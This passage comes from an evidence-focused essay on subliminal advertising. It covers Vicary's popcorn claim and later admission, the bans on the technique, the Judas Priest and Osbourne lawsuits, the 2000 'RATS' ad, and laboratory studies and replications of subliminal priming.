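Almost half of the people who wrote in said they had been hungry or thirsty during the programme. "Phone now" can't explain this, since it has nothing to do with food, but the popcorn story can. By early 1958 many viewers had heard that hidden messages made people eat and drink, so when the presenter asked them to guess, food was the obvious answer. They then only had to think back over the evening for a feeling that matched. Anyone who spends half an hour watching television on a Sunday night has a fair chance of wanting a snack, and viewers who would normally have forgotten the feeling by bedtime now took it as evidence.

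The letters also came from a selected group, since viewers who had felt nothing unusual had little reason to write. "Almost half" therefore describes the people who wrote, not the whole audience, most of whom may have noticed no hunger. Some viewers who already suspected a trick may really have become hungry from thinking about popcorn. The letters are not enough to separate real hunger from hunger that people remembered or reinterpreted afterwards, but neither kind would have come from the flashes.

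Later researchers produced the same sort of suggestion on purpose. In the 1980s some Americans believed that rock records contained satanic messages that could be heard when played backwards. Brannon and Brock's *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy* describes experiments in which Vokey and his colleague Don Read played such recordings to listeners, who heard the messages only when they knew which words to expect.

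Pratkanis and two colleagues tested self-help tapes that supposedly contained inaudible messages. They gave each volunteer a tape meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, but deliberately mislabeled half of the tapes. After five weeks of daily listening, volunteers tended to believe they had improved in whatever the label promised, regardless of which tape they had heard. Their test scores showed no such improvement. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the labels probably caused the belief.

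Awareness checks can therefore go wrong in both directions, since people may also report an influence that wasn't there, as the Canadian viewers did. Brannon and Brock speculate that this mistake can be comforting, because someone who has broken a diet may prefer to blame an advertiser. They say this could be tested by checking whether people suspect hidden messages more often for cigarettes and rich food than for harmless products.

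### Two tests with sales figures

None of this measured sales, which Vicary had said he could change. Henry Link, president of the Psychological Corporation, a research company, challenged him to repeat the experiment under controlled conditions, with an independent firm supervising. According to Pratkanis, purchases of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not change.

This trial would settle the matter if it were better documented, and many later accounts treat it as though it does. Pratkanis relies on a 1984 *Advertising Age* article by Walter Weir, written about 25 years after the event, and gives no sales figures, audience size or duration. Vokey also reports the trial but cites Pratkanis, so the two accounts count as one. The result is believable because it agrees with the other tests. But anyone who rejects Vicary's claim for lack of data has the same reason to be cautious about relying heavily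 on this refutation.

Melvin De Fleur and Robert Petranoff of Indiana University published the best of the early tests in 1959. They advertised a food product on an Indianapolis television station, with subliminal messages for one week and with ordinary commercials designed to attract as much attention as possible for another. According to Van Rillaer, sales rose by 1% in the subliminal week, which was within the range of chance, and by 282% in the week of ordinary commercials.

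If the shops normally sold 100 packets a week, they would have sold 101 with the hidden messages and 382 with the ordinary, visible commercials. The ordinary commercials reached the same market, and their effect was easy to see in the sales figures, so a defender of subliminal advertising could not blame the hidden messages' weak result on an unwanted product, too few viewers, or sales counted in the wrong shops.

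Van Rillaer says the experiment had all the scientific rigour required, which is a bit generous. It compared different weeks, so it shares some of the kiosk owner's problem, and it involved one product in one city. The weather is very unlikely to have nearly quadrupled the sales of a food product, but it could easily have hidden a change of two or three per cent. A rise that small might still be worth money to a large company. The Indianapolis result does fairly convincingly rule out a hidden message that works as well as a visible one.

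Messaris complains that research on subliminal advertising has compared hidden messages with no message but never with an equivalent visible one, which is arguably the comparison that matters most to an advertiser. De Fleur and Petranoff came close in 1959, although an eye-catching commercial contains much more than a slogan, so the two aren't strictly equivalent.

### What Vicary admitted in 1962

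Vicary gave an interview to *Advertising Age* in 1962. By then his Subliminal Projection Company no longer existed and he was working for the business information firm Dun & Bradstreet. His remarks have been reported in two versions.

Accounts differ on what Vicary admitted. Vokey writes that he admitted making the whole thing up, and Appel and Van Rillaer also say that he admitted inventing the results. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* gives a milder version, in which he conceded only that he had too little data.

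Pratkanis gives the longest quotation, and it is closer to the milder version. Vicary said his company had done no research beyond what it needed to file for a patent. He had "a small amount of data—too small to be meaningful", and he thought it had been wrong to use the data for promotion. According to Cecil Adams, he also called the invention a "gimmick". He does not say in any of these quotations that he invented the figures. Pratkanis nevertheless introduces the interview as an announcement that the study was a fabrication meant to bring customers to a failing business.

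That is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a six-week test on 45,699 people would not produce a small amount of data. If Vicary was telling the truth in 1962, what he told reporters in 1957 was false, whether he had inflated a much smaller trial or run none at all. It is safe to say that he admitted in the interview to having no meaningful data, but saying that he admitted he made it up goes further than the words these writers quote.

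Reports from the cinema also conflict on whether there was ever a test. The trade magazine B&T says that the manager told *Motion Picture Daily* the experiment had had no impact, which implies that some experiment took place. UnHerd says the owner denied that Vicary had ever carried one out. Both reports can be accurate only if the manager knew something that the owner didn't. Either account rules out a 57.5% rise in popcorn sales.

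Stuart Rogers drew on his own memories in a 1992 article, *How a Publicity Blitz Created the Myth of Subliminal Advertising*. He had begun studying psychology at Hofstra College in the month of the press conference, and remembered professors teaching Vicary's claim with enthusiasm. In his telling, Vicary was out of work and used the announcement to approach the heads of large New York companies, offering to consult for a retainer while he developed the process. Rogers also wrote that the press helped by printing Vicary's news release without asking for proof.

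Later writers also credit Rogers with going to Fort Lee and finding a cinema too small for the crowds that Vicary described. The claimed attendance works out at about 1,090 people a day for six weeks, which a big cinema with several showings could manage but a small one could not. However, Rogers was writing 35 years after the event, and he gave the length of the flashes as 1/60,000 of a second, a twentieth of the length in the 1957 reports. His article is better evidence of why Vicary might have wanted the publicity than of what happened in the cinema.

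It remains uncertain whether Vicary ever ran his experiment on a paying audience. Not everyone who repeated the story knew of the doubts. Packard retold it in *The People Shapers* in 1977 as a frightening example of behaviour control, and Van Rillaer found that Packard cited neither a source for the experiment nor any of its critics. Around 1990, Pratkanis asked a manufacturer of subliminal self-help tapes for evidence that they worked. The manufacturer was surprised that a psychologist needed to ask, and told him about the popcorn and Coke study.

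## Why subliminal messages were banned without proof that they worked

On 6 November 1957, less than eight weeks after James Vicary's press conference, the American broadcasters' national association responded with a memo to its members about subliminal advertising. In May 1958 it added a ban to its television and radio codes. Harry Schiller's *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review article from the early 1980s, adds that the association had no way to enforce the ban and never looked for violations.

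Unlike the association's code, the ABC network's policy on subliminal messages depended on evidence. According to Silverglate (1990), in *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment*, the network announced in 1957 that it would not broadcast such messages until it had full information about their effect.

Officials were under pressure too. Broadcasting (1957), a trade magazine, reported that some citizens had written to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, because they feared the technique could "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies. According to Time, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assured an outraged congressman that his agency was investigating. But the law forbade the FCC to censor broadcasts, and the chairman wasn't sure it had full authority over the matter.

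Some stations were already experimenting with subliminal messages. On alternate days for two weeks, one in Bangor, Maine, asked viewers to write in, flashing the request every eleven seconds. In 1958 two congressmen introduced bills to penalise subliminal advertising on television, but neither got out of committee, nor did another bill in 1959. The industry's own ban had probably made a law seem less urgent. The ban cost broadcasters almost nothing, since their income came from visible commercials.

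### What the rules prohibit

In November 1958 the British minister responsible for broadcasting told Parliament that subliminal advertising would already breach the Television Act of 1954, because the Act required advertisements to be clearly recognisable as advertisements, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of debates. He was answering an MP's question about a "keep watching" sign on a Welsh station, and he accepted an assurance that viewers could plainly see the sign. Parliament later passed an explicit ban, which is now in the Communications Act 2003 and covers programmes as well as advertisements.

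The FCC moved more slowly. In 1957 it only advised stations to be cautious, and in 1971 it still allowed subliminal messages in the entertainment parts of programmes. Before Christmas 1973, several stations showed a commercial for a children's game called Husker-Du with the words "Get it" hidden in it. The company blamed an "exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house and withdrew the commercial. In January 1974 the FCC issued a public notice condemning the technique. A notice has less legal force than a regulation, but FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows that the federal rulebook still referred to the 1974 notice in January 2025.

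In the 1980s, the American agency that regulates alcohol also prohibited subliminal advertisements for drinks, and the European Community banned subliminal advertising in its 1989 broadcasting directive. The EU's AI Act, written decades later, also uses the word "subliminal".

| Rule | Operative words | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' code (1978 wording) | "an attempt is made to convey information" below "the threshold of normal awareness" | Technique |
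| FCC notice, 1974 | "whether effective or not", such broadcasts are "intended to be deceptive" | Intent, presumed from the technique |
| US rule on alcohol advertising | a device that conveys, "or attempts to convey", a message too brief to perceive normally | Technique |
| European directive, 1989 | advertising "shall not use subliminal techniques" | Technique |
| UK Communications Act 2003 | techniques that "exploit the possibility of conveying a message" without people being "aware, or fully aware" | Technique and lack of awareness |

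None of these rules requires proof that subliminal messages work. The FTC's general law against deceptive advertising was more demanding. In 1981 one of the agency's lawyers told Schiller that it would need proof that an advertiser had used the technique on purpose and that the technique had a significant impact on commerce. The FTC therefore could not have acted against an advertiser whose subliminal messages had no effect.

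The British wording, which Ofcom's *Extracts from relevant UK legislation* reprints in full, is the broadest because it also covers "otherwise influencing their minds" without people being fully aware of what has happened. Read literally, it might include one of Ernest Dichter's prune advertisements, which viewers could see without realising that it was affecting how they felt about prunes.

The British cases that drew attention in the 1980s were much narrower and involved very short images. In 1984 a minister told Parliament that the BBC had acted to prevent any more brief, unrelated inserts in a comedy series (Hansard, 1984). Soon afterwards a 14-year-old boy froze a frame of the satirical puppet show *Spitting Image* and found the face of his uncle, the campaigner Norris McWhirter, on the body of a naked woman. McWhirter took out a summons against the regulator. Charteris reported in *Image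 results in reminder* that its director-general admitted to two "misjudgments" and sent the television companies new guidance. Showing the image was the offence, whether or not it affected viewers' opinion of McWhirter.

### Wilson Key finds sex everywhere

Wilson Bryan Key's *Subliminal Seduction* (1973) gave the public a new version of Vicary's story. Key said that advertisers hid words and pictures, mostly about sex and death, in printed advertisements. He said that they worked the letters S-E-X into the natural lines of hands and faces, and that every large political campaign in the United States and Canada had used such techniques for at least 25 years.

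In one of his examples, from a congressional race in Virginia, the hidden letters appeared in every candidate's literature except that of one who couldn't afford an advertising agency. A candidate complained to the state election commission, which refused the complaint. The literature made without an agency is a weak control, because hands and faces are full of short crossing lines, and anyone who searches them long enough will find an X. A fair test would have mixed agency portraits with amateur snapshots and asked people who didn't know which was which to look for letters.

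The psychologist Timothy Moore wrote in Skeptical Inquirer in 1996 that Key's books contain no references or documentation. The books still found serious readers, including Schiller, who relied on Key heavily and suggested that the best evidence for subliminal persuasion might be the money the advertising industry spent on it. Vance Packard had defended motivation research in much the same way, but he could at least show that businesses paid for it.

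The industry's denials were not very rigorous either. At a 1981 hearing on the proposed alcohol rule, Charles Adams of the American Association of Advertising Agencies argued that subliminal commercials couldn't exist, because too many people at the advertiser, the agency, the production house and the broadcaster would have to keep the secret. Asked whether anyone checked, he said no, because the industry was confident there was nothing to find. The need for secrecy is a decent argument against a practice as widespread as Key described, but a weaker one against a single case, since the Husker-Du commercial had aired only eight years earlier, and Adams himself had told the hearing about it.

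Martha Rogers and Christine Seiler later asked advertising practitioners and their clients across the United States whether they used subliminal advertising, and published the survey in 1994 as *The Answer Is No*. Anyone using a disreputable technique would have a reason to lie, so the survey can't rule out a few exceptions. But together with the shortage of confirmed cases, it makes a large hidden industry very unlikely.

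In the 1958 survey, fewer than half of respondents had heard of subliminal advertising. In a 1983 survey by Eric Zanot, David Pincus and Joseph Lamp, 81% of the people who had heard of it thought that advertisers were using it. According to Moore, surveys also found that high schools and colleges were teaching it.

### The Judas Priest trial

A court in Reno, Nevada, heard a case based on this belief in the summer of 1990. In December 1985 two young men, Raymond Belknap and James Vance, had attempted suicide after hours of drinking, smoking marijuana and listening to the heavy metal band Judas Priest. Belknap died. Vance was severely injured and died three years later. Their parents sued the band and its record company, claiming that a song on the 1978 album *Stained Class* contained the hidden words "Do it", and that these words had set off an impulse already present in both men.

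The American constitution strongly protects song lyrics that people can hear, so the parents' case depended on the words being hidden. The defence argued that free speech covers hidden words too. In 1989 the judge, Jerry Carr Whitehead, rejected that argument, which allowed the case to go to trial. He reasoned that people who don't know about a message can't weigh it, answer it or avoid it, so it adds nothing to the exchange of ideas and invades their privacy.

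According to Moore, who testified for the defence, the families then had to prove that the sound was on the record, that somebody had put it there deliberately, that it was subliminal, and that it had contributed to the suicides. The judge accepted that the sound was there, but thought it was an accidental combination of a guitar chord and the singer breathing out.

He also accepted that it was subliminal, because ordinary listeners could make it out only after technicians had isolated and amplified it. Moore considers this a mistake, because a sound that people can't consciously hear may not register in the brain at all, as with a dog whistle. To show that the words were subliminal, someone would have had to play the song with and without them to listeners who said they heard no difference, and find that these listeners could still guess better than chance which version was playing. Neither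 side presented such a test.

Key was a witness for the families but probably did them little good. He told the court that there were subliminal messages on Ritz crackers and in the Sistine Chapel, and that science is "what you can get away with at any point in time". Their more persuasive expert was Howard Shevrin, a psychologist who had studied subliminal influence for over twenty years. Shevrin argued that people can refuse a command they hear, but may mistake a hidden one for their own wish. When a defence lawyer asked for the research behind this opinion, Shevrin referred to hundreds of experiments. When the lawyer asked him to name one, he eventually mentioned three or four, and in Moore's view none came close to showing that a hidden command could change anyone's motives.

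The school counsellor's testimony further weakened this theory. She said Vance had told her the record was giving them the message to "just do it". If he had heard the words, they weren't subliminal, and on Shevrin's account they would have lost their special power. The judge nevertheless took her testimony as support for subliminal perception.

For the defence, Anthony Pratkanis described his experiment with mislabelled self-help tapes. The families said the two young men already wanted to do what the hidden messages told them. The same is true of people who buy self-help tapes, yet the tapes hadn't worked. A clinical psychologist testified about the men's histories of violence at home, drug abuse and depression, and an earlier suicide attempt by Belknap.

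Whitehead ruled for the band in August 1990. He found that the research didn't show that subliminal messages could lead to suicide, and that the strongest evidence showed "no behavioral effects other than anxiety, distress or tension". He added that other factors explained what the two men had done. Moore was on the winning side, but the quoted parts of the ruling support his account on the main point. The families also failed to prove that the band put the words there on purpose, which UDaily gives as the reason for the verdict.

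In 1991 a court in Georgia considered a similar suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne. According to the court's opinion in *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), the parents first blamed lyrics that anyone could hear, then dropped this claim and said the lyrics were a subliminal message that listeners could understand only after electronic adjustment. They lost because they couldn't show that the record contained a subliminal message. But the judge cited Whitehead's earlier ruling on free speech and said that a real subliminal message would have had no constitutional protection. American courts had thus created an exception to free speech for a kind of message that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

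### One frame in 900

The dispute came up again ten years later, in a presidential election. In September 2000 Democrats noticed that a Republican television advertisement about Al Gore's plan for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, showed the word "RATS". It was the last four letters of "bureaucrats", appeared in larger letters than any other word in the advertisement, and stayed on screen for a thirtieth of a second, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bush Defends "Rats" Ad* (2000). That is far longer than Vicary's supposed flashes, and some attentive viewers could probably have seen it.

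Two Democratic senators complained to the FCC. The man who made the advertisement said he had intended no subliminal message, and the Republican candidate, George W. Bush, accepted his word. "One frame out of 900 hardly in my judgment makes a conspiracy," Bush said (CBS News, *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC*, 2000). By then the advertisement had run for two weeks, and the Republican Party said it was coming off the air as planned.

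The FCC wrote to 217 television stations that might have shown the advertisement. It asked whether their executives had known about the word and, if so, why they had broadcast it, according to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*. These questions made sense under the 1974 notice, because the FCC could punish a station only for something it knew about. The inquiry was not designed to find out whether the word had cost Gore any votes. The agency's enforcement bureau answered the senators by letter in March 2001, and the FCC penalized no station.

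### Is a ban on something useless worth having?

A ban on subliminal messages can be justified even if they don't work. If someone slips a sugar pill into a stranger's drink, believing it to be a sedative, the pill does nothing, but most people would say the act was wrong. Whitehead's reasons for denying protection to hidden messages can be read this way. An advertiser who flashes a slogan too fast to see is trying to get around the viewer's judgment, and the attempt is objectionable even if it fails.

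Moore replies that Whitehead's ruling makes sense only if hidden messages have the power the families claimed. A message that never registers can't manipulate anyone. This is a good answer to the claim that the messages invaded listeners' privacy, but it doesn't excuse the attempt to manipulate them. It also raises the question of whether a harmless attempt needs its own law.

The practical argument for a ban is that it does little harm. A cinema that can't flash "eat popcorn" can still put the same words on a slide that everyone can read. Silverglate, who was generally suspicious of restrictions on speech, accepted that advertisers would quickly switch to other methods. If a ban costs society $10,000 a year and a working technique would do $10 million of damage, the ban is worth having if there is more than one chance in a thousand that the technique works. In 1958 nobody could confidently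 have put the chance lower than that. A rule about technique is also easy to enforce, because an investigator can stop the tape and look for the message, whereas proving an effect takes an experiment.

Banning subliminal messages in advertising loses almost nothing useful. The FCC made an exception in the late 1970s, Time reported, when it allowed a station in Wichita, Kansas, to use a subliminal message in an emergency. The message urged a murderer to contact the police chief, and it didn't work. The police could have made the same appeal openly. Art is a harder case. Warner Brothers acknowledged using brief images of a death mask in *The Exorcist*, and Silverglate argued that film-makers and musicians should be free to use such effects for their own sake. The European rule applies only to advertising, so it doesn't restrict them, but the British rule does.

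A ban may also do less obvious harm by making people believe in the technique, since they may reasonably assume that governments don't prohibit things that have no effect. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the surveys can't separate the influence of the rules from that of Key's books or the popcorn story. But the belief survives even where people ought to check. When Australia's media regulator investigated a television network in 2008 for flashing logos during a broadcast, a national media programme said it was still unsettled whether subliminal advertising worked. Crikey's *Back to the 50s* (2008) replied that hundreds of scientists had already found no measurable effect on consumers.

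The harm is easier to see in the American lawsuits. Treating hidden words as uniquely dangerous gave grieving parents a legal reason to look for them. In the Osbourne case, a family changed its claim from audible lyrics to inaudible ones. The Judas Priest trial was long and expensive, and it drew attention to two syllables on a record when there was much better evidence about violence, drugs and depression.

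Regulators also have limited attention. After the Indianapolis test of 1959, in which ordinary commercials easily outsold hidden messages, anyone worried about the power of advertising had more reason to study the visible ones. Checking for hidden frames doesn't prevent such study, but it can give the impression that somebody has dealt with manipulation. In the autumn of 2000 the FCC questioned 217 stations about a single frame of a Republican commercial. The other 899 frames contained the attack on Gore's health plan, which the Republicans presumably paid to broadcast because they expected it to change votes.

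## What later experiments found about subliminal influence

The bans on subliminal messages didn't depend on whether the messages worked, but psychologists kept testing them. Experiments after 1960 gradually separated subliminal perception, in which a person's brain registers something the person doesn't consciously see or hear, from subliminal persuasion, in which such a message changes what the person believes, wants or does. Laboratories can produce subliminal perception fairly reliably. The evidence for subliminal persuasion is much weaker, and its most promising results have not held up well when others repeated the tests.

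### Making a word invisible

A short flash often isn't enough to hide a word, so experimenters usually follow it at once with a mask, such as a row of random letters in the same place. The mask interrupts conscious processing of the word. In *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion*, Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999) compare this to putting pasta in cold water to stop it cooking, but add that some processing continues afterwards. Researchers call the hidden word a prime and look for priming, which is its effect on how people respond to whatever comes next.

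National Academies Press' *Subliminal Self-Help* describes a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Cheesman and Merikle. Volunteers saw the name of a colour, then a mask, then a patch of colour that they had to name as fast as they could. The researchers varied the time between the word and the mask.

| Time before the mask | What people said | Picked the right word out of four | Time saved when word and patch matched |
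|---|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds | They saw the word clearly | 100% | About 95 milliseconds |
| About 56 milliseconds | They were only guessing | 66% | About 40 milliseconds |
| About 30 milliseconds | They were only guessing | 25%, the same as chance | Under 10 milliseconds |

With a delay of 56 milliseconds, people sincerely said they couldn't see the words, but their guesses were right far more often than chance. Psychologists call this the subjective threshold, where people believe they see nothing. At the objective threshold, their guesses are no better than chance. Priming was clear at the subjective threshold and almost absent at the objective one, so much of what counts as subliminal perception probably happens when people see slightly more than they realise.

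Awareness checks therefore vary a lot in strictness. Doyen and colleagues (2014) mention multiple-choice tests, ratings of how visible the prime was, and ratings of confidence. Researchers who only asked people whether they saw anything would have counted the 56-millisecond words as invisible.

A subliminal message must be faint enough to go unnoticed but strong enough to have an effect, and the range between the two is narrow. Brannon and Brock compare the problem to spiking someone's tonic water with vodka to make them worse at a video game. A dose too small to taste may also be too small to affect how they play.

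### Liking a shape nobody recognises

*Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, 1980) tested an effect closer to an advertiser's interests than naming a colour a twenty-fifth of a second faster. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and the two psychologists wanted to know whether this happens even when people don't recognise what they have seen.

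The researchers first shortened the flashes and dimmed the light until a preliminary group could no longer recognise the shapes. Then they showed ten irregular octagons to each of 24 new volunteers, five times each, for a thousandth of a second. Afterwards the volunteers saw ten pairs clearly, each with one old octagon and one new one, and said which they liked better and which they had seen before. Half the volunteers had been shown one set of octagons and half the other, so the results couldn't come from one set being prettier.

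People correctly identified the old octagon 48% of the time, about what guessing would give, but they preferred it 60% of the time. Over 240 choices, guessing would produce about 120 preferences for the old shapes, typically give or take 8. The volunteers preferred the old ones roughly 144 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The experiment was too small to rule out slight recognition, such as a true rate of 52%. But 17 of the 24 people picked out the old shapes more often when choosing which they liked than when trying to recognise them, and only four did so less often.

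Brannon and Brock report that other laboratories have reproduced the result, but they point out that an advertiser needs people to buy popcorn, not just to like the word. A 1987 experiment came a little closer to showing an effect on behaviour. People who had been shown a man's photograph subliminally were more likely to side with him in a staged disagreement soon afterwards, but the effect was weak and didn't appear in other measures of behaviour.

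Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc suggested that people might process feelings partly separately from recognition. Later work gives this idea less support. Lahteenmaki and colleagues (2015) concluded that people must be visually aware of a stimulus to judge either what it is or whether it is pleasant, and that they work out what it is first.

Words have meanings as well as shapes, so they are a better model of a slogan. Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues developed a more reliable test of hidden words, which the University of Washington described in *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996). More than 300 volunteers sorted nearly 500 words into male and female names, or into pleasant and unpleasant words. Just before each word, a hidden one flashed between two strings of consonants. The volunteers had only about four-tenths of a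 second to answer, and they made many more mistakes when the hidden and visible words belonged to different categories.

The hidden word had an influence only if it came no more than a tenth of a second before the visible one. Greenwald also thought that a two-word message such as "eat popcorn" was too complicated to understand unconsciously. If so, James Vicary's sales figures are even harder to believe, because his customers would have had to get the message from a single word and act on it within about a tenth of a second.

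### Listening to Jabberwocky backwards

In 1982 a radio announcer in Lethbridge, Canada, asked Vokey and Don Read, two psychologists at the local university, about satanic messages in rock music. A visiting pastor was telling audiences that bands recorded these messages backwards and that young listeners absorbed them without noticing. Vokey and Read saw that the pastor was treating the presence of a message as proof of its effect. They decided to test whether anyone could understand backward speech at all.

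Researchers played recordings of ordinary sentences backwards to 65 students. They asked some questions about how the recordings sounded and others about what the sentences meant.

| What the students had to judge | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Was the speaker male or female? | 98.9% | 50% |
| Did the same man speak both passages? | 78.5% | 50% |
| Was it English, French or German? | 46.7% | 33.3% |
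| Was a given word in the sentence? | 55.8% | 50% |
| Was it a question or a statement? | 52.1% | 50% |
| Did two sentences mean the same? | 44.8% | 50% |
| Did the sentence make sense? | 45.2% | 50% |
| Was it a nursery rhyme, Christian, satanic, pornographic or an advertisement? | 19.4% | 20% |

The students were paying attention, because they could judge the speaker's sex and the type of sentence from the same recordings. They heard the voice but almost none of the meaning. The two results near 45% are too far below 50% to be luck. For the pairs, at least, the students may have judged by sound, since the sentences with the same meaning were in the active and the passive voice and so sounded different. This is simpler than the explanation a believer could argue for, that the students understood the sentences and somehow reversed their answers.

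Another test checked for influence without asking the students about it. They heard sentences such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument" played backward, then wrote down words the experimenter read aloud, including one that could be spelled "read" or "reed". Earlier research had found that hearing such sentences forward makes people more likely to choose the rarer spelling, even when they don't recognise the word as one they heard earlier. The backward sentences had no such effect.

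Vokey and Read also tested Wilson Key's claim that the hidden word "sex" makes advertisements more memorable. They put the word into holiday photographs three or four times, put nonsense syllables into the same places in others, and left a third set unaltered. People remembered the "sex" photographs no better than the others, either immediately or two days later. Key made no such comparison when he showed a gin advertisement to more than a thousand people, 62% of whom reported feeling aroused, romantic or sensuous. As Pratkanis points out, nobody knows how many would have said so without the letters supposedly hidden in the ice cubes.

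The research on backward speech may have stopped a law. In 1983 a bill requiring warning labels on records with backward messages had passed in Arkansas and reached the governor's desk. After a local newspaper put the research on its front page, the bill went back to the state senate, which defeated it. Headlines elsewhere correctly said that professors had found no satanic messages in rock music, but the professors hadn't looked for any.

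### Tapes that may have contained nothing

Americans spent about $50 million on subliminal self-help tapes in 1987, according to an estimate cited in a National Academies Press publication. One company's catalogue had more than a hundred programmes, including one meant to restore hearing and separate tapes for people who wanted a divorce and people who didn't.

Greenwald, Pratkanis and two colleagues published the main test of such tapes, *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, in 1991. It combines Pratkanis's experiment with mislabelled memory and self-esteem tapes with two repetitions. The three experiments involved 237 people, all of whom wanted the improvement the tapes offered. The tapes again failed to do what their makers claimed, though more than a third of the users thought they had improved in whatever the label named.

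Everyone's memory and self-esteem scores rose somewhat, whichever tape they had used. The researchers call this a general placebo effect. Practice may also have helped, because everyone took the tests twice. Neither explanation depends on the hidden messages, and people with the "wrong" tape gained as much.

Merikle had meanwhile tested whether the tapes contained messages. He made about 40 voice prints from four companies' cassettes and found no sign of speech. Very faint speech might not show up in a voice print, so he also asked people to tell a message tape from an otherwise identical tape without messages, and they couldn't. The products were probably useless, but a tape with no detectable message is a poor test of whether hidden messages can influence people. Experiments in which researchers made the messages themselves provide better evidence.

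### Twenty-three results and one average

By the 1990s, five of the nine major reviews of subliminal advertising had concluded that it didn't work, and four that it did or might. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, tried to settle the matter by combining the results statistically. He kept only studies that measured some kind of consumer choice and gave enough detail to calculate an effect. This excluded Vicary's claim and the Indianapolis television test, and left 23 results from nine articles.

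The average correlation between getting a hidden message and choosing the product was 0.0585, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If two groups are the same size and half of all the people choose the product, a correlation of this size means that about 53% choose it in the group with the message and 47% in the group without. Trappey calls the effect very small and ranks it just above the effect of aspirin on heart attacks. That comparison doesn't fully support his point, because doctors think aspirin's small effect is worth having, and many advertisers would gladly pay for six extra customers in every hundred.

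The quality of the 23 results is a better reason for doubt. Only three were statistically significant in favour of subliminal advertising. Ten came from a single article and used the same number of people each time, so they are hardly independent evidence. Fourteen measured which advertisement people preferred or what they intended to buy, rather than a purchase. The average fairly summarises these studies, but it is not a forecast of sales.

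### Lipton Ice and the thirsty student

In 2006 Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus, working in the Netherlands, proposed that earlier researchers had tested the wrong brand on the wrong people. In Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, Stroebe explains that people in a shop often take the first suitable drink that comes to mind. A hidden message might bring a brand to mind slightly faster, but it would have little effect if people already think of the brand, as they do with Coca-Cola, or if they don't want a drink.

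The researchers chose Lipton Ice, an iced tea that students considered thirst-quenching but didn't usually name as their favourite. Volunteers did an attention task on a computer while either "Lipton Ice" or nonsense syllables flashed repeatedly, for 23 milliseconds at a time. They then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. Thirsty people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice if its name had been flashed.

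In a second experiment, the researchers made some volunteers thirsty by giving them salt drops under a pretext. Among the thirsty people, 30% chose Lipton Ice without the subliminal brand name, and more than 80% chose it with the name. Among the others, the share rose from 20% to about half. Both effects are very large, and the one in the thirsty group is more than eight times Trappey's average. The results also fit the theory imperfectly, because the share rose by about 30 points even among people who supposedly had no reason to respond.

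Later experiments found more conditions on the effect. In 2011 the Dutch group found that the flashes worked only on thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but didn't drink it regularly. The British Psychological Society reports a further study in which a warning about the hidden messages protected people equally well whether it came before or after the flashes. Bermeitinger and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern with dextrose pills sold as an aid to concentration. Only tired people took more of the brand they had seen in hidden flashes.

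The conditions are plausible, but each one gives researchers another subgroup in which they could find an effect by chance. If a message does nothing, and a team tests five separate subgroups with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the team has about a 23% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Researchers can limit this problem by preregistration, which means publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data. UnHerd cites the lack of preregistration as one reason to distrust the 2006 study, and says it probably wouldn't replicate.

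The BBC tested subliminal advertising in January 2015, with Stroebe's advice. BBC News' *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* reports that 98 people from a radio show's audience ate crisps to make them thirsty, then sat in a theatre in two groups, one with red blindfolds and one with black. The BBC played the same three-minute clip from a spy drama twice, with a different group blindfolded each time. In one showing, "Lipton" flashed for 10 milliseconds every five seconds. The volunteers then chose between Lipton iced tea and water.

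Slightly more people in the Lipton group chose the tea, but the difference could have been due to chance. With about 49 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points, and occasionally 20. The test would almost certainly have detected a 50-point effect, but it could easily have missed a 10-point one. It also differed from the original in ways that may matter. The flashes were less than half as long, many people said they weren't thirsty despite the crisps, and the clip briefly showed somebody drinking water.

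A more careful attempt to replicate the effect came from the University of Würzburg. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge reports a first experiment with 230 people, where some results suggested that a hidden drink brand had influenced choices. A second experiment kept only the most promising condition, made 146 people as thirsty as possible, and found no effect. This is what usually happens when the first result was luck. If the 146 people were split into two equal groups, the experiment should have detected an effect close to the size of the original Dutch one, though perhaps not a difference of a few points.

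### Pratkanis against Epley

In a 1992 article in the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*, Pratkanis said he had collected more than two hundred academic papers on subliminal processes and found no clear evidence in any of them that hidden messages influence behaviour. Some studies hadn't controlled for what the participants or experimenters expected, some reported only their successes, and in others the message wasn't properly hidden. He borrowed the physicist Richard Feynman's term "cargo-cult science" for work that looks like science but is done without a scientist's habit of self-doubt.

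One of his examples long predated Vicary. In 1900 a psychologist named Dunlap reported that lines too faint to see could produce an optical illusion about length. Two other laboratories failed to reproduce this, but a 1913 advertising textbook still cited it as evidence of a powerful tool for advertisers. In 1931 another researcher found that the illusion became more common as the lines got closer to being visible, so Dunlap's volunteers had probably seen them some of the time.

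Epley and colleagues replied in 1999 that Pratkanis was right about the tapes, the backward messages and the letters in ice cubes, but that his article was incomplete because newer masking experiments had found effects on judgment and even behaviour. In one that they cited, graduate students rated their own research ideas lower after a subliminal flash of their supervisor's scowling face than after one of a smiling colleague.

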